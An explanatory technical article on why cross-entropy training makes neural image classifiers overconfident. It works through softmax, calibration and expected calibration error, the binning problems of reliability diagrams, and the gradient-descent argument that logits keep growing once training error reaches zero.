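# How cross-entropy training makes image classifiers overconfident

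## Confidence, cross-entropy and calibration in an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or truck. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which output a probability for every class. The probability of the class a network chooses is its estimate of how likely that answer is to be right. Engineers usually train these networks by minimising cross-entropy, a measure of error that falls as the probability of the correct class rises. The trained networks are often overconfident, meaning that the probabilities they give their answers are too high. For example, of the new pictures that a network labels with 95 percent probability, perhaps only 80 percent belong to the class it names.

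*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) drew wide attention to overconfidence. It compared a 5-layer network of a 1990s design with a 110-layer network on sorting images into 100 classes. The large network classified more images correctly, but its average probability for the predicted class was well above its accuracy, while in the small network the two nearly agreed. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) then found that the probabilities on the training images kept rising during training even after the network classified all of them correctly.

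### One image through the network

An image classifier with three classes (cat, dog and truck) receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. Successive layers transform these numbers using adjustable parameters called weights, and the last layer outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each class. A logit can be any real number. For example, the logits for one photograph might be 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for truck.

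The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)).

The three exponentials for the photograph are 7.389, 2.718 and 0.368, which sum to 10.475. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.705 for cat, 0.260 for dog and 0.035 for truck. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, here cat, and the confidence is that probability, 0.705. With K classes, confidence cannot fall below 1/K.

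Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three would not change the probabilities. Doubling them to 4, 2 and −2 keeps the prediction as cat but raises the confidence to 0.879. A network can therefore become more confident without changing any of its predictions, because its logits grow.

The cross-entropy loss for one image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class, which is why statisticians also call it the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. If the photograph shows a cat, the loss is −ln 0.705 = 0.35. If it shows a dog, the loss is 1.35, and if it shows a truck, 3.35. The loss does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) point out in *Classifier Calibration* that the outputs (0.8, 0.2, 0.0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) have the same loss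 on an image of the first class. The loss grows without limit as the probability of the correct class goes to 0. It would reach 0 only at a probability of exactly 1, which softmax never produces from finite logits.

Accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly, is a much coarser measure than cross-entropy. If a ten-class network picks the right class for an image, its accuracy is the same whether its confidence is 0.40 or 0.99, but its cross-entropy on that image is 0.92 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

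### Training

Training adjusts the weights to lower the average cross-entropy on a set of labelled images. The standard procedure, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small batch of images, computes how the loss on that batch would change with each weight, and moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the length of the step. One pass through all the training images is called an epoch.

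In their main training run, Mukhoti and colleagues trained a network for 350 epochs on 45,000 images, in batches of 128, which makes 352 steps per epoch. Their learning rate followed a stepped schedule, starting at 0.1 and dropping to 0.01 after epoch 150 and to 0.001 after epoch 250. The high initial rate allows quick progress, and the two sudden cuts let the weights settle. Each image passed through the network 350 times, with small random shifts and mirror flips but always with the same label.

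Most recipes add weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights. Training then minimises the cross-entropy plus ½λ‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ is a small constant. In plain gradient descent with λ = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1, both common values, the penalty shrinks every weight by one part in 100,000 at each step.

Researchers divide their images into three sets. They train the network on the training set, use the validation set to make choices such as the learning rate, the value of λ or the epoch at which to stop, and use the test set only to measure how well the finished network does on new images. Much of the research on overconfidence uses CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32-by-32-pixel colour images. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images in ten equal classes, and CIFAR-100 has 60,000 different images in 100 equal classes. Both Guo and colleagues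 and Mukhoti and colleagues split each collection into 45,000 training, 5,000 validation and 10,000 test images.

Most of the networks in these studies are residual networks, or ResNets, which He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). In these networks, a shortcut adds the input of every few layers to their output, so those layers only have to learn a correction to that input. This change made very deep networks trainable. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary 110-layer network misclassified more than 60 percent of images, while a residual network of the same depth had a test error of 6.43 percent. The number in a name such as ResNet-110 is its layer count.

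Networks of this kind can fit their training set almost perfectly. He and colleagues trained one with 1,202 layers whose training error fell below 0.1 percent, while its test error was 7.93 percent. A network with zero training error, meaning it classifies every training image correctly, still has a cross-entropy above 0 on those images.

### Calibration

A network is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy. Out of 100 predictions that it makes with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Guo and colleagues write the condition for perfect calibration as

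P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1,

where Y is the true class of a randomly drawn image, Ŷ the predicted class and P̂ the confidence. In words: among all images on which the confidence equals p, the share of correct predictions is p.

Calibration is a property of a set of predictions. A single prediction made with confidence 0.7 always differs from the outcome, by 0.3 if it is right and 0.7 if it is wrong. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of ten predictions at 0.7, which are perfectly calibrated if seven of them are right. The idea comes from weather forecasting. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability and shows how often it rained in each group. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49 percent, or 53 percent of the time.

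Overconfidence is miscalibration in which average confidence exceeds accuracy on a stated set of images. The set must be stated because the same network can be overconfident on new images but not on those it trained on. Overconfidence harms people who act on the probabilities. Silva Filho and colleagues show that if wrongly accepting a case is four times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the best rule is to accept only when the probability is above 0.8. With an overconfident network, that rule accepts cases whose real chance of being right is below 0.8.

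A well-calibrated classifier can still be inaccurate. One that gave each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes a probability of 0.1 on every image would be perfectly calibrated but right only one time in ten. The condition above applies only to the probability of the predicted class. Stricter versions require the probability of each class, or the whole list of probabilities at once, to match the observed frequencies. Lane calls the version for the predicted class the most common, and most studies of image classifiers measure it.

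### Bins, reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Nobody can check the formal condition directly, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two images receive exactly the same value. The usual way round this is to group predictions into bins. With M bins of equal width, bin m holds the predictions with confidence above (m − 1)/M and up to m/M. For each bin one then computes three numbers:

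- bin accuracy, the share of its predictions that are correct;
- bin confidence, the average confidence of its predictions;
- bin occupancy, the share of all predictions that fall into it.

The table works this out for an invented set of 20 predictions by a ten-class network, with five bins.

| Confidence bin | Confidence of the correct predictions | Confidence of the wrong predictions | Occupancy | Bin confidence | Bin accuracy |
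|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | none | none | 0% | – | – |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 10% | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.45, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.55 | 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.65, 0.75 | 0.69, 0.71 | 20% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.85, 0.93, 0.94, 0.96, 0.97, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.90, 0.98 | 50% | 0.95 | 0.80 |

A reliability diagram plots these results, with confidence on the horizontal axis and one bar per bin whose height is the bin's accuracy. For a perfectly calibrated network, the tops of the bars follow the diagonal. A bar that ends below the diagonal indicates overconfidence, and one that ends above it indicates underconfidence. In the example, the bar for 0.4 to 0.6 meets the diagonal, the two to its right end 0.20 and 0.15 below it, and the one to its left ends 0.15 above it.

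Accuracy should be compared with the bin confidence, not the middle of the bin. The middle of the last bin is 0.90, so an accuracy of 0.80 appears to leave a gap of 0.10. The predictions in that bin have an average confidence of 0.95, so the real gap is 0.15. Using the middle can shift the gap by up to half the bin's width, which matters most where predictions cluster near one edge, as they do near confidence 1.

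A plain reliability diagram also leaves out occupancy, the number of predictions in each bin. In the example, the overshoot on the left comes from two predictions and the shortfall on the right from ten, but the bars don't show this difference. Many papers therefore add a chart of the occupancies. For the training set, this second chart is more informative than the reliability diagram because it shows where the images are as they move between bins.

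Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It is the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin, without its sign, averaged with the occupancies as weights:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin Bₘ and n is the total. The example gives 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.13. Overconfidence, by contrast, keeps the sign. The 20 predictions have an average confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.65, so this network is overconfident by 0.10. The ECE is larger because the underconfident bin adds to it instead of cancelling part of the rest.

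Equal-count bins, also called equal-mass or equal-frequency bins, each contain the same number of predictions. Mukhoti and colleagues report ECE with both equal-width and equal-count bins, because most of a trained network's predictions lie in the highest equal-width bins, which therefore dominate the ECE. In the example, using five equal-count bins of four predictions each raises the ECE from 0.13 to 0.16, even though the network and images are the same.

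An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the predictions were binned, and small samples distort it further. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated network a million times, with 200 predictions in each run, and computed the ECE with 15 equal-width bins. The true error was zero, but the measured ECE was usually well above zero. They found less bias with equal-count bins. Fifteen equal-width bins were the most popular choice when they wrote, and papers as recent as *Socrates Loss* (2026) still use equal-width bins. The choice of bins matters little for the large gaps that cross-entropy training produces on CIFAR-100, often above 0.10 on 10,000 test images, but it matters much more when two well-calibrated networks differ by a fraction of a percentage point.

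Temperature scaling is a common repair for a trained network. It divides all logits by a single number T. The engineer keeps the weights fixed and picks the T that minimises cross-entropy on the validation set. With T = 2, the logits of the photograph become 1, 0.5 and −0.5, and the confidence drops from 0.705 to 0.547. The prediction is still cat, because dividing by a positive number cannot change which logit is largest.

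### Cross-entropy as a proper loss

That a repair should be needed at all is odd, because cross-entropy has a property that ought to make the probabilities come out right. Suppose that some pictures are so blurred that cats and dogs look alike in them, and that 80 percent of such pictures show cats. If the network gives "cat" the probability s and "dog" the rest, its expected cross-entropy on these pictures is

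−(0.8 ln s + 0.2 ln(1 − s)).

The expected cross-entropy loss is 0.59 at s = 0.6, 0.50 at s = 0.8 and 0.93 at s = 0.99, where s is the probability the network assigns to "cat". The minimum is at s = 0.8, the true frequency of cats. A network that assigned a probability near 1 would have a lower loss on the cat images but a much higher loss on the dog images.

The same holds for any number of classes. Let q be the list of true class probabilities and p the list that the network outputs, and write ℓ(p, q) for the expected loss when labels follow q. A loss is proper if ℓ(q, q) ≤ ℓ(p, q) for every p and q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) gives this definition and notes that cross-entropy is strictly proper. For cross-entropy, the excess expected loss from outputting p instead of q is Σₖ qₖ ln(qₖ/pₖ),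 the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 only when p = q. A network that reached the lowest possible expected cross-entropy over all images would output the true probabilities and so be calibrated.

Minimising a proper loss does not always produce a calibrated classifier, despite a widespread belief that it does. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) found a version of this belief in the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular software library, and gave a counterexample in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* Their example has one measurement x and two classes, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1 for the first class and between −1 and 3 for the second. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so it cannot follow those two jumps.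 The curve with the lowest cross-entropy is badly calibrated, even when the classifier is fitted to the entire distribution rather than a limited sample.

This explanation does not go far for a deep residual network, because the network is so flexible. Its problem is nearly the opposite. The guarantee concerns the expected loss over all images, but training minimises the average loss over the training images. In the blurred example, the expected loss includes both outcomes, four cats for every dog, but a particular blurred picture in the training set has only one label. If that label is cat, the picture's share of the training loss is −ln s, which keeps falling as s rises past 0.8 towards 1. Błasiok and colleagues attribute the poor calibration of older image classifiers to this gap, because those networks fitted small datasets completely, so that lowering the training loss was very different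 from lowering the loss on new images. This does not yet explain, step by step, how minimising a proper loss on 45,000 labelled pictures leads to wrong probabilities on the next 10,000.

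## How training images move into the highest confidence bin

Rising confidence is easiest to see on the training images, because we can save a few copies of a network during training and compare their confidence on the same images. Mukhoti and colleagues did this with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

### The ResNet-50 run

The network comes from the main training run, which lasted 350 epochs. The run used stochastic gradient descent with a momentum of 0.9, so each step also includes 90 percent of the previous step.

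Mukhoti and colleagues computed the network's confidence on the training images at epochs 100, 200, 300 and 350, and sorted the images by confidence into 25 bins, each 0.04 wide. For each epoch they drew a reliability diagram and a chart of how the images were spread across the bins. The top bin holds every image with confidence above 0.96. The two lowest bins are always empty, because confidence in a ten-class network cannot fall below 0.1.

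With each epoch, images moved from the lower bins to the top one. By epoch 300 the network classified every training image correctly, but some images were still in lower bins. Some of these had moved to the top bin by epoch 350. The paper doesn't give the number of images in each bin, so readers can only estimate the size of each shift from the charts.

The learning rate complicates the comparison. Mukhoti and colleagues cut it tenfold at epochs 150 and 250, so one cut falls between the plots for epochs 100 and 200 and the other between those for 200 and 300. The changes across these intervals may owe as much to the cuts as to the extra training. Between epochs 300 and 350 the rate stayed at 0.001, and training continued to minimise the same loss for 17,600 steps on images that the network already classified correctly. Few images were left to move into the highest confidence bin, but this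 interval is the clearest evidence in the four plots that confidence keeps rising at zero training error.

Mukhoti and colleagues also recorded the average training cross-entropy at every epoch. It broadly fell throughout the run, which is consistent with the plots.

### Making the two plots from saved models

The public code for these experiments, *focal calibration* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020), includes a script that trains a ResNet-50 with cross-entropy by default, and offers trained models for download. Seeing training images move into the highest confidence bin requires copies of the same network from several epochs.

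1. Save the weights at several epochs, at least two of them after training accuracy has reached 100 percent.
2. Load one copy and keep its weights fixed. Turn off the random shifts and mirror flips, so that the plots for different epochs describe exactly the same pictures.
3. Pass all 45,000 training images through the network, leaving out the 5,000 validation images. For each image, record the confidence and whether the predicted class matches the label.
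4. Assign each image to a bin. With 25 bins, the bin number is 25 times the confidence, rounded up. A confidence of 0.97 gives 24.25 and belongs in bin 25, while 0.96 gives exactly 24 and belongs in bin 24.
5. Compute the accuracy, average confidence and occupancy of each bin.
6. Draw the reliability diagram from the bin accuracies and, below it, the occupancies on the same horizontal axis. Repeat for the other saved copies, with the same bins and the same vertical scale.

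The vertical scale in the occupancy charts of Mukhoti and colleagues differs between epochs, so bars of equal height at epochs 100 and 350 represent different shares of the training set.

The two plots need to be read together. A reliability diagram doesn't show how many images are in each bin, so Guo and colleagues put a histogram of confidence above each of theirs. A bar computed from very few images can also be badly wrong by chance. With two images in a bin, for example, the bar's height can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) shows a diagram for a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, in which the leftmost bar is far from the diagonal only because its bin is nearly empty.

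An occupancy chart does not show accuracy. Before training error reaches zero, the top bin can include images that the network confidently assigns to the wrong class, and the chart counts them along with the rest.

Other designs show both kinds of information in one chart. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) shades each bar of the reliability diagram by the share of images in its bin. Silva Filho and colleagues describe giving each bar a confidence interval, which is wide where the bin holds few images. A separate occupancy chart is more convenient for following the drift, because bar lengths are easier to compare across epochs than shades.

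### Reading the plots at zero training error

Once the network classifies every training image correctly, every occupied bin has an accuracy of 1, so its bar reaches the top of the diagram whatever the confidence of its images. So no bar in the ResNet-50 run could change height between epochs 300 and 350. A bar could only disappear when its bin emptied or appear when an image entered an empty bin.

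*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) sets the accuracy of an empty bin to 0 by convention, so a program that follows this convention draws no bar for it. A bin in which every prediction is wrong also has no bar, but the occupancy chart shows which bins are empty.

At zero training error, all the bars end above the diagonal, which usually indicates underconfidence. The network is underconfident on the training images, since its average confidence is below its accuracy of 1. This doesn't show whether it is underconfident on new images, because the network has already fitted the labels used to score it.

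The expected calibration error also becomes simpler. Every bin accuracy is 1 and no bin confidence exceeds 1, so the gap in each bin is 1 − conf(Bₘ) and

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · (1 − conf(Bₘ)) = 1 − average confidence.

Morosini and colleagues prove this and point out that training ECE at zero training error does not depend on the binning. It is the same with 15 or 25 bins, and with equal-width or equal-count bins, so the binning problems that affect ECE on new images do not arise.

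An invented set of 100 training images, all correctly classified at both epochs, shows what changes and what does not.

| | Earlier epoch | Later epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Confidences | 60 images at 0.98, 30 at 0.80, 10 at 0.50 | 97 images at 0.99, 3 at 0.90 |
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Height of every occupied bar | 1 | 1 |
| Occupancy of the top bin (above 0.96) | 60% | 97% |
| Average confidence | 0.878 | 0.987 |
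| Training ECE | 0.122 | 0.013 |
| Average cross-entropy | 0.148 | 0.013 |

At the earlier epoch, the three groups of images contribute 0.60 × 0.02, 0.30 × 0.20 and 0.10 × 0.50 to the ECE, for a total of 0.122. Putting all 100 images into a single bin gives the same ECE, since the accuracy is 1 and the mean confidence is 0.878. The reliability diagram has three full-height bars at the earlier epoch and two at the later one, but it doesn't show that the top bin has grown from 60 images to 97.

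At the later epoch, the ECE and the average cross-entropy agree to three decimals because the two measures treat confident, correct predictions almost identically. A correctly classified image with confidence p has a loss of −ln p and contributes 1 − p to the ECE. The loss is always larger, but the two values become almost equal as p approaches 1. The training loss and training ECE therefore follow nearly the same downward curve late in training.

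A network can classify every training image correctly without putting any of them in the top bin. Morosini and colleagues also trained small networks with mean squared error, which is lowest when the logit of the correct class is 1 and all the others are 0. With ten classes, softmax turns those logits into a confidence of e/(e + 9), or about 0.23. A network that reached this optimum would have zero training error, but all its images would fall in the sixth of 25 bins, where the bar would have height 1. The networks in the experiment were severely underconfident, as expected from this calculation.

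### What the plots hide

A bin 0.04 wide can hide changes in confidence near 1. If the confidence on an image rises from 0.97 to 0.9999, its cross-entropy falls about 300-fold, from 0.030 to 0.0001, but the image stays in the top bin and neither plot changes. Once nearly all images are in that bin, the plots barely change, and a reader could wrongly conclude that confidence has stopped rising. Training ECE does change, but a table with three decimals would show it falling from 0.030 to 0.000 and hide any later decrease.

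Equal-count bins are one remedy. With 25 bins, each holds 1,800 of the 45,000 images, and the boundaries between bins move up as confidence rises. An occupancy chart would no longer be useful because every bar would stand at 4 percent, but a plot of the boundaries against the epoch would show the rise in confidence.

On an ordinary axis those boundaries crowd together just below 1, so it helps to plot 1 − confidence on a logarithmic axis. A rise in confidence from 0.97 to 0.9999 then appears as a drop from 0.03 to 0.0001, or about two and a half powers of ten. Computers usually store probabilities to about seven significant digits, so a confidence of 0.99999999 is rounded to exactly 1, and 1 − confidence becomes 0, which can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis. Adding up the probabilities of the other classes gives 1 − confidence directly and avoids this problem.

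Occupancy charts also show only net movement. If 2,000 images enter the top bin between two epochs and 500 leave it, the chart shows a gain of 1,500. The plots of Mukhoti and colleagues therefore cannot show whether any images moved back to a lower bin between epochs 300 and 350. Checking this would require recording each image's confidence at every epoch and comparing the values.

### How far one network carries the claim

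The four pairs of plots describe a single network on a single dataset. They show that confidence on training images can keep rising after the network classifies all of them correctly, but not how common this is or how quickly it happens in other networks. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper by Mukhoti and colleagues, complained that the paper does not make clear whether they used weight decay, which affects how large the weights grow. The paper's appendix says only that settings it does not mention keep the defaults of the standard models.

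Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Output Smoothing Regularization*, trained a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs, in four separate runs, and counted the training images whose correct class received a probability above a chosen threshold. By epoch 50, more than 10,000 images, at least a fifth of the training set, were above 0.99. This threshold is stricter than the 0.96 at which the top bin of the ResNet-50 plots begins, and the count excludes confident mistakes because it uses the probability of the correct class.

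Cheng and colleagues also measured each picture's complexity by the variety of grey levels in a black-and-white version of it. Simpler pictures tended to pass the threshold earlier. Confidence therefore rises faster for some images than for others, and a large part of the training set can be near maximum confidence long before the network has fitted the rest. The count at epoch 50 covers this early part of the rise, not what happens after training error reaches zero.

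For that later stage, the results of Morosini and colleagues are more useful, although they don't include occupancy charts for this experiment. They trained a much smaller ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps, about 28 epochs, from three random starts. Training accuracy was 100.0 percent and training ECE was 0.000, both with stochastic gradient descent and with AdamW, a method that adapts the step length to each weight. These two numbers are enough to estimate the occupancy of the top bin. At zero training error, the ECE is the average of 1 − confidence over all training images. Images outside the top bin have a confidence of 0.96 or less, so each has a value of at least 0.04 in that average, and the ECE can round to 0.000 only if there are very few of them. Even allowing for the largest possible rounding error in both figures, at least 97 percent of the training images were in the top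 bin.

The optimiser makes some difference. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights around which the loss stays low, again gave a training accuracy of 100.0 percent. Training ECE was 0.006, so the average confidence was about 0.994. The same arithmetic now guarantees only that a little over 80 percent of the images were in the top bin.

Carrell and colleagues trained more kinds of network on 10,000 synthetic pictures of cars and trucks. They used residual and other convolutional networks, as well as two newer non-convolutional designs, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers. They report that training ECE stayed close to 0 throughout training across these designs. Average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, because gaps of opposite sign cancel in the averages but not in the ECE. So if a network's training error and training ECE both approach 0, its average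 confidence on the training images must approach 1. Training error and training ECE both approached 0 in the run that Carrell and colleagues plot in detail, which used a vision transformer.

This evidence is indirect, and Carrell and colleagues state their claim informally. They do not define how close to 0 is close enough, and they say that the claim does not hold universally. Morosini and colleagues found a different pattern in a small network with two hidden layers, whose training ECE started low, peaked during training and then fell again. The disagreement concerns the period when the network still misclassifies some training images. During that period, the bars of a training-set reliability diagram may lie on the diagonal or well away from it. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, its training ECE equals 1 − average confidence, so a training ECE that falls towards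 0 means that average confidence is rising towards 1.

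## Why cross-entropy keeps raising confidence at 100 percent training accuracy

A network that classifies every training image correctly has no training mistakes left to correct, but its cross-entropy is still above 0 and training keeps lowering it. The usual explanation of rising confidence runs in four steps:

1. Cross-entropy is above 0 for any finite logits, and its gradient is never 0.
2. On an image that the network classifies correctly, multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 lowers the loss.
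3. Gradient descent moves the weights in directions that lower the loss, so the logits grow.
4. The confidence on every training image therefore tends to 1.

Mukhoti and colleagues state the argument in terms of the weights and call the effect weight magnification. Cross-entropy reaches its minimum only when the norm of the weights, the square root of the sum of their squares, is infinite. The claims about the loss follow from short, exact calculations. The claim about gradient descent is much harder to prove, and mathematicians have done so only for some models.

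### The gradient on the logits

For an image of class y with logits z₁ to z_K, the loss is

L = −ln p_y = −z_y + ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Its derivatives with respect to the logits are

∂L/∂z_y = −(1 − p_y) for the correct class, and ∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ for every other class.

The network already classified the cat photograph correctly, with logits of 2, 1 and −1 for cat, dog and truck and probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The gradient of the loss with respect to these logits is −0.295, 0.260 and 0.035. A gradient descent step of size 1 changes the logits to 2.295, 0.740 and −1.035, which raises the confidence from 0.705 to 0.802.

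With finite logits, the predicted probability of the correct class, p_y, never reaches 1, so the cross-entropy gradient on the correct logit stays negative. The gradient shrinks as p_y rises. At p_y = 0.999 its magnitude is 0.001, about 300 times smaller than for the cat photograph. The gradient of mean squared error, in contrast, is exactly 0 once the correct logit is 1 and the others are 0.

### Scaling all the logits

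Suppose that we multiply all the logits by a number s. The loss becomes

L(s) = −s·z_y + ln(exp(s·z₁) + … + exp(s·z_K)),

and its derivative with respect to s is

dL/ds = (p₁z₁ + … + p_K z_K) − z_y,

where the probabilities are those at scale s. The bracket is the average of the logits, weighted by their probabilities. If the correct logit is the largest, this average must lie below it, so the derivative is negative. For the cat photograph the average is 1.635, and the derivative at s = 1 is 1.635 − 2 = −0.365.

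If the same photograph shows a dog, the derivative is 1.635 − 1 = 0.635, so scaling up the logits increases the loss. When the correct class has a logit close to the largest, scaling up can lower the loss at first. For example, with logits of 2, 1.9 and 0 and the second class correct, a slight increase in scale lowers the loss because it reduces the third class's probability by more than it raises the first's. At a large enough scale, every misclassified image has a positive derivative.

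Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, prove that multiplying the logits by a constant s > 1 leaves the predicted class unchanged and never lowers its confidence. They conclude that training keeps enlarging the logits of images the network already classifies correctly.

A network can easily scale its logits because its last layer is linear. That layer multiplies the features from the earlier layers by a weight matrix and usually adds a constant for each class, so multiplying the weights and constants by s > 1 multiplies every logit by s. At zero training error, this lowers the loss on every training image. Therefore, no finite setting of the weights with zero training error can be a minimum of the training loss, whatever the earlier layers look like.

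If the network misclassifies even one training image, the loss has a minimum at a finite logit scale. Suppose the network classifies 99 of 100 training images from ten classes correctly, and on each image it gives its predicted class a logit of m and the other nine a logit of 0. If c is the confidence, each correctly classified image contributes −(1 − c)m to the derivative of the loss with respect to the scale, and the misclassified one contributes c·m. The total is 0 when 99(1 − c) = c, or c = 0.99, so the best scale makes the confidence equal to the training accuracy. If the network classifies all 100 images correctly, the total is 0 only at c = 1, which no finite scale can reach.

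### Margin and confidence with ten classes

The logit margin of an image is the correct class's logit minus the largest logit among the other classes. If there are ten classes and the nine wrong ones have equal logits, a margin of m gives a confidence of 1/(1 + 9·exp(−m)).

| Margin | Confidence | Loss | Gradient on the correct logit | Derivative of the loss when all logits scale up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
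| 0 | 0.10 | 2.303 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 1.461 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.370 | −0.31 | −0.93 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.059 | −0.057 | −0.29 |
| 6 | 0.978 | 0.022 | −0.022 | −0.13 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.003 | −0.003 | −0.024 |

Any positive margin gives a correct prediction, so accuracy is the same from the second row to the last. An image with a margin of 1 is already classified correctly, but its confidence is far below the top bin of the ResNet-50 plots, which starts at 0.96 and corresponds to margins above 5.4. Past a margin of about 5, each increase of 2.3 divides the difference between the confidence and 1 by ten.

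For a given margin, confidence is lowest when all the wrong logits are equal. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) gives the general formula for confidence as 1/(1 + the sum of exp(−Δⱼ)), where Δⱼ is the lead of the predicted class over class j. Confidence rises with each of these leads as long as the prediction stays the same. If only one wrong class has a non-negligible probability, a margin of about 3.2 is enough for a confidence of 0.96. With 100 classes and 99 equal wrong logits, the same confidence requires a margin of 7.8.

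Morosini and colleagues use this relation to prove that, at zero training error with K classes, the ECE of a whole training set lies between Q/K and (K − 1)Q, where Q is the average of exp(−margin) over the training images. Training ECE at that stage is 1 minus the average confidence, so the bounds tie average confidence to the margins. In the ten-class example with a margin of 6, the upper bound is 0.0223 and the true value is 0.0218. Q is sensitive to the smallest margins, because one image with a margin of 1 adds as much to it as about 1,100 images with a margin of 8.

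### Gradient descent on separable data

Gradient descent takes smaller steps as the gradient shrinks, so it could travel only a finite distance along a direction that lowers the loss. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) showed how far it travels for linear classifiers.

Soudry and colleagues' basic case has two classes, labelled 1 and −1, and a classifier that computes a single score w·x, the sum of the input values weighted by w. The sign of the score gives the class. The data are linearly separable if some weight vector w* classifies every training example correctly. For such data, they first prove that the loss has no minimum at any finite w. The dot product of w* and the gradient is a sum with one term per training example. Each term is the slope of the loss, which is negative, times the example's margin under w*, which is its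 score counted as positive when the example is on the correct side. Every margin under w* is positive, so the sum is negative and the gradient cannot be 0 at any finite w. Yet gradient descent with a small enough learning rate on a smooth loss drives the gradient to 0. This is possible only if the weights grow without limit and the margin of every training example goes to infinity.

The main theorem gives the speed. After t steps the weights are

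w(t) = ŵ·log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. The direction of ŵ is the one that keeps the closest training examples as far as possible from the boundary. The loss falls as 1/t. The logarithm comes from the exponential tail of the loss: when the smallest margins are about log t, the gradient is about exp(−log t) = 1/t, which is also the amount by which log t grows in one step.

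Soudry and colleagues also prove a version of this result for softmax cross-entropy with several classes. Each class's weight vector again grows as log t, and under the limiting vectors the correct class's logit exceeds every other class's by at least 1 on every training example. The logit margin of every training example therefore grows at least as fast as log t, apart from a bounded term, and the gap between its confidence and 1 shrinks at least as fast as 1/t.

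A model with one weight w shows how fast confidence grows. Suppose the loss is exp(−w) and gradient descent starts at w = 0 and takes very small steps. If t is the number of steps times the learning rate, then w = log(1 + t). The logistic function, which is softmax for two classes, turns this weight into a confidence of (1 + t)/(2 + t).

| t | Weight | Loss | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
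| 23 | 3.18 | 0.042 | 0.96 |
| 98 | 4.60 | 0.010 | 0.99 |
| 998 | 6.91 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Each additional 9 in the confidence, such as going from 0.99 to 0.999, takes about ten times as long as the one before. Confidence never stops rising, but it soon rises too slowly to see on an ordinary plot.

*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee et al., 2019) traces the divergence to a general property of the loss. Any loss that keeps falling as the margin grows, without ever reaching its lower limit, has no minimum at finite weights on separable data. The hinge loss is 0 beyond a fixed margin, so gradient descent on it typically stops at finite weights. The paper also extends the result on the limiting direction to networks with several linear layers, provided that training drives the loss to 0.

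### From linear classifiers to deep networks

The last layer of an image classifier is linear in the features, although the whole network is not linear in its inputs. If the features stopped changing during training and were linearly separable, the theorem would apply to the last layer from then on. Soudry and colleagues also cover a network in which only one layer trains, provided the units that pass positive inputs and block negative ones eventually stop switching between the two. Standard ResNet training does not exactly meet the conditions for either case.

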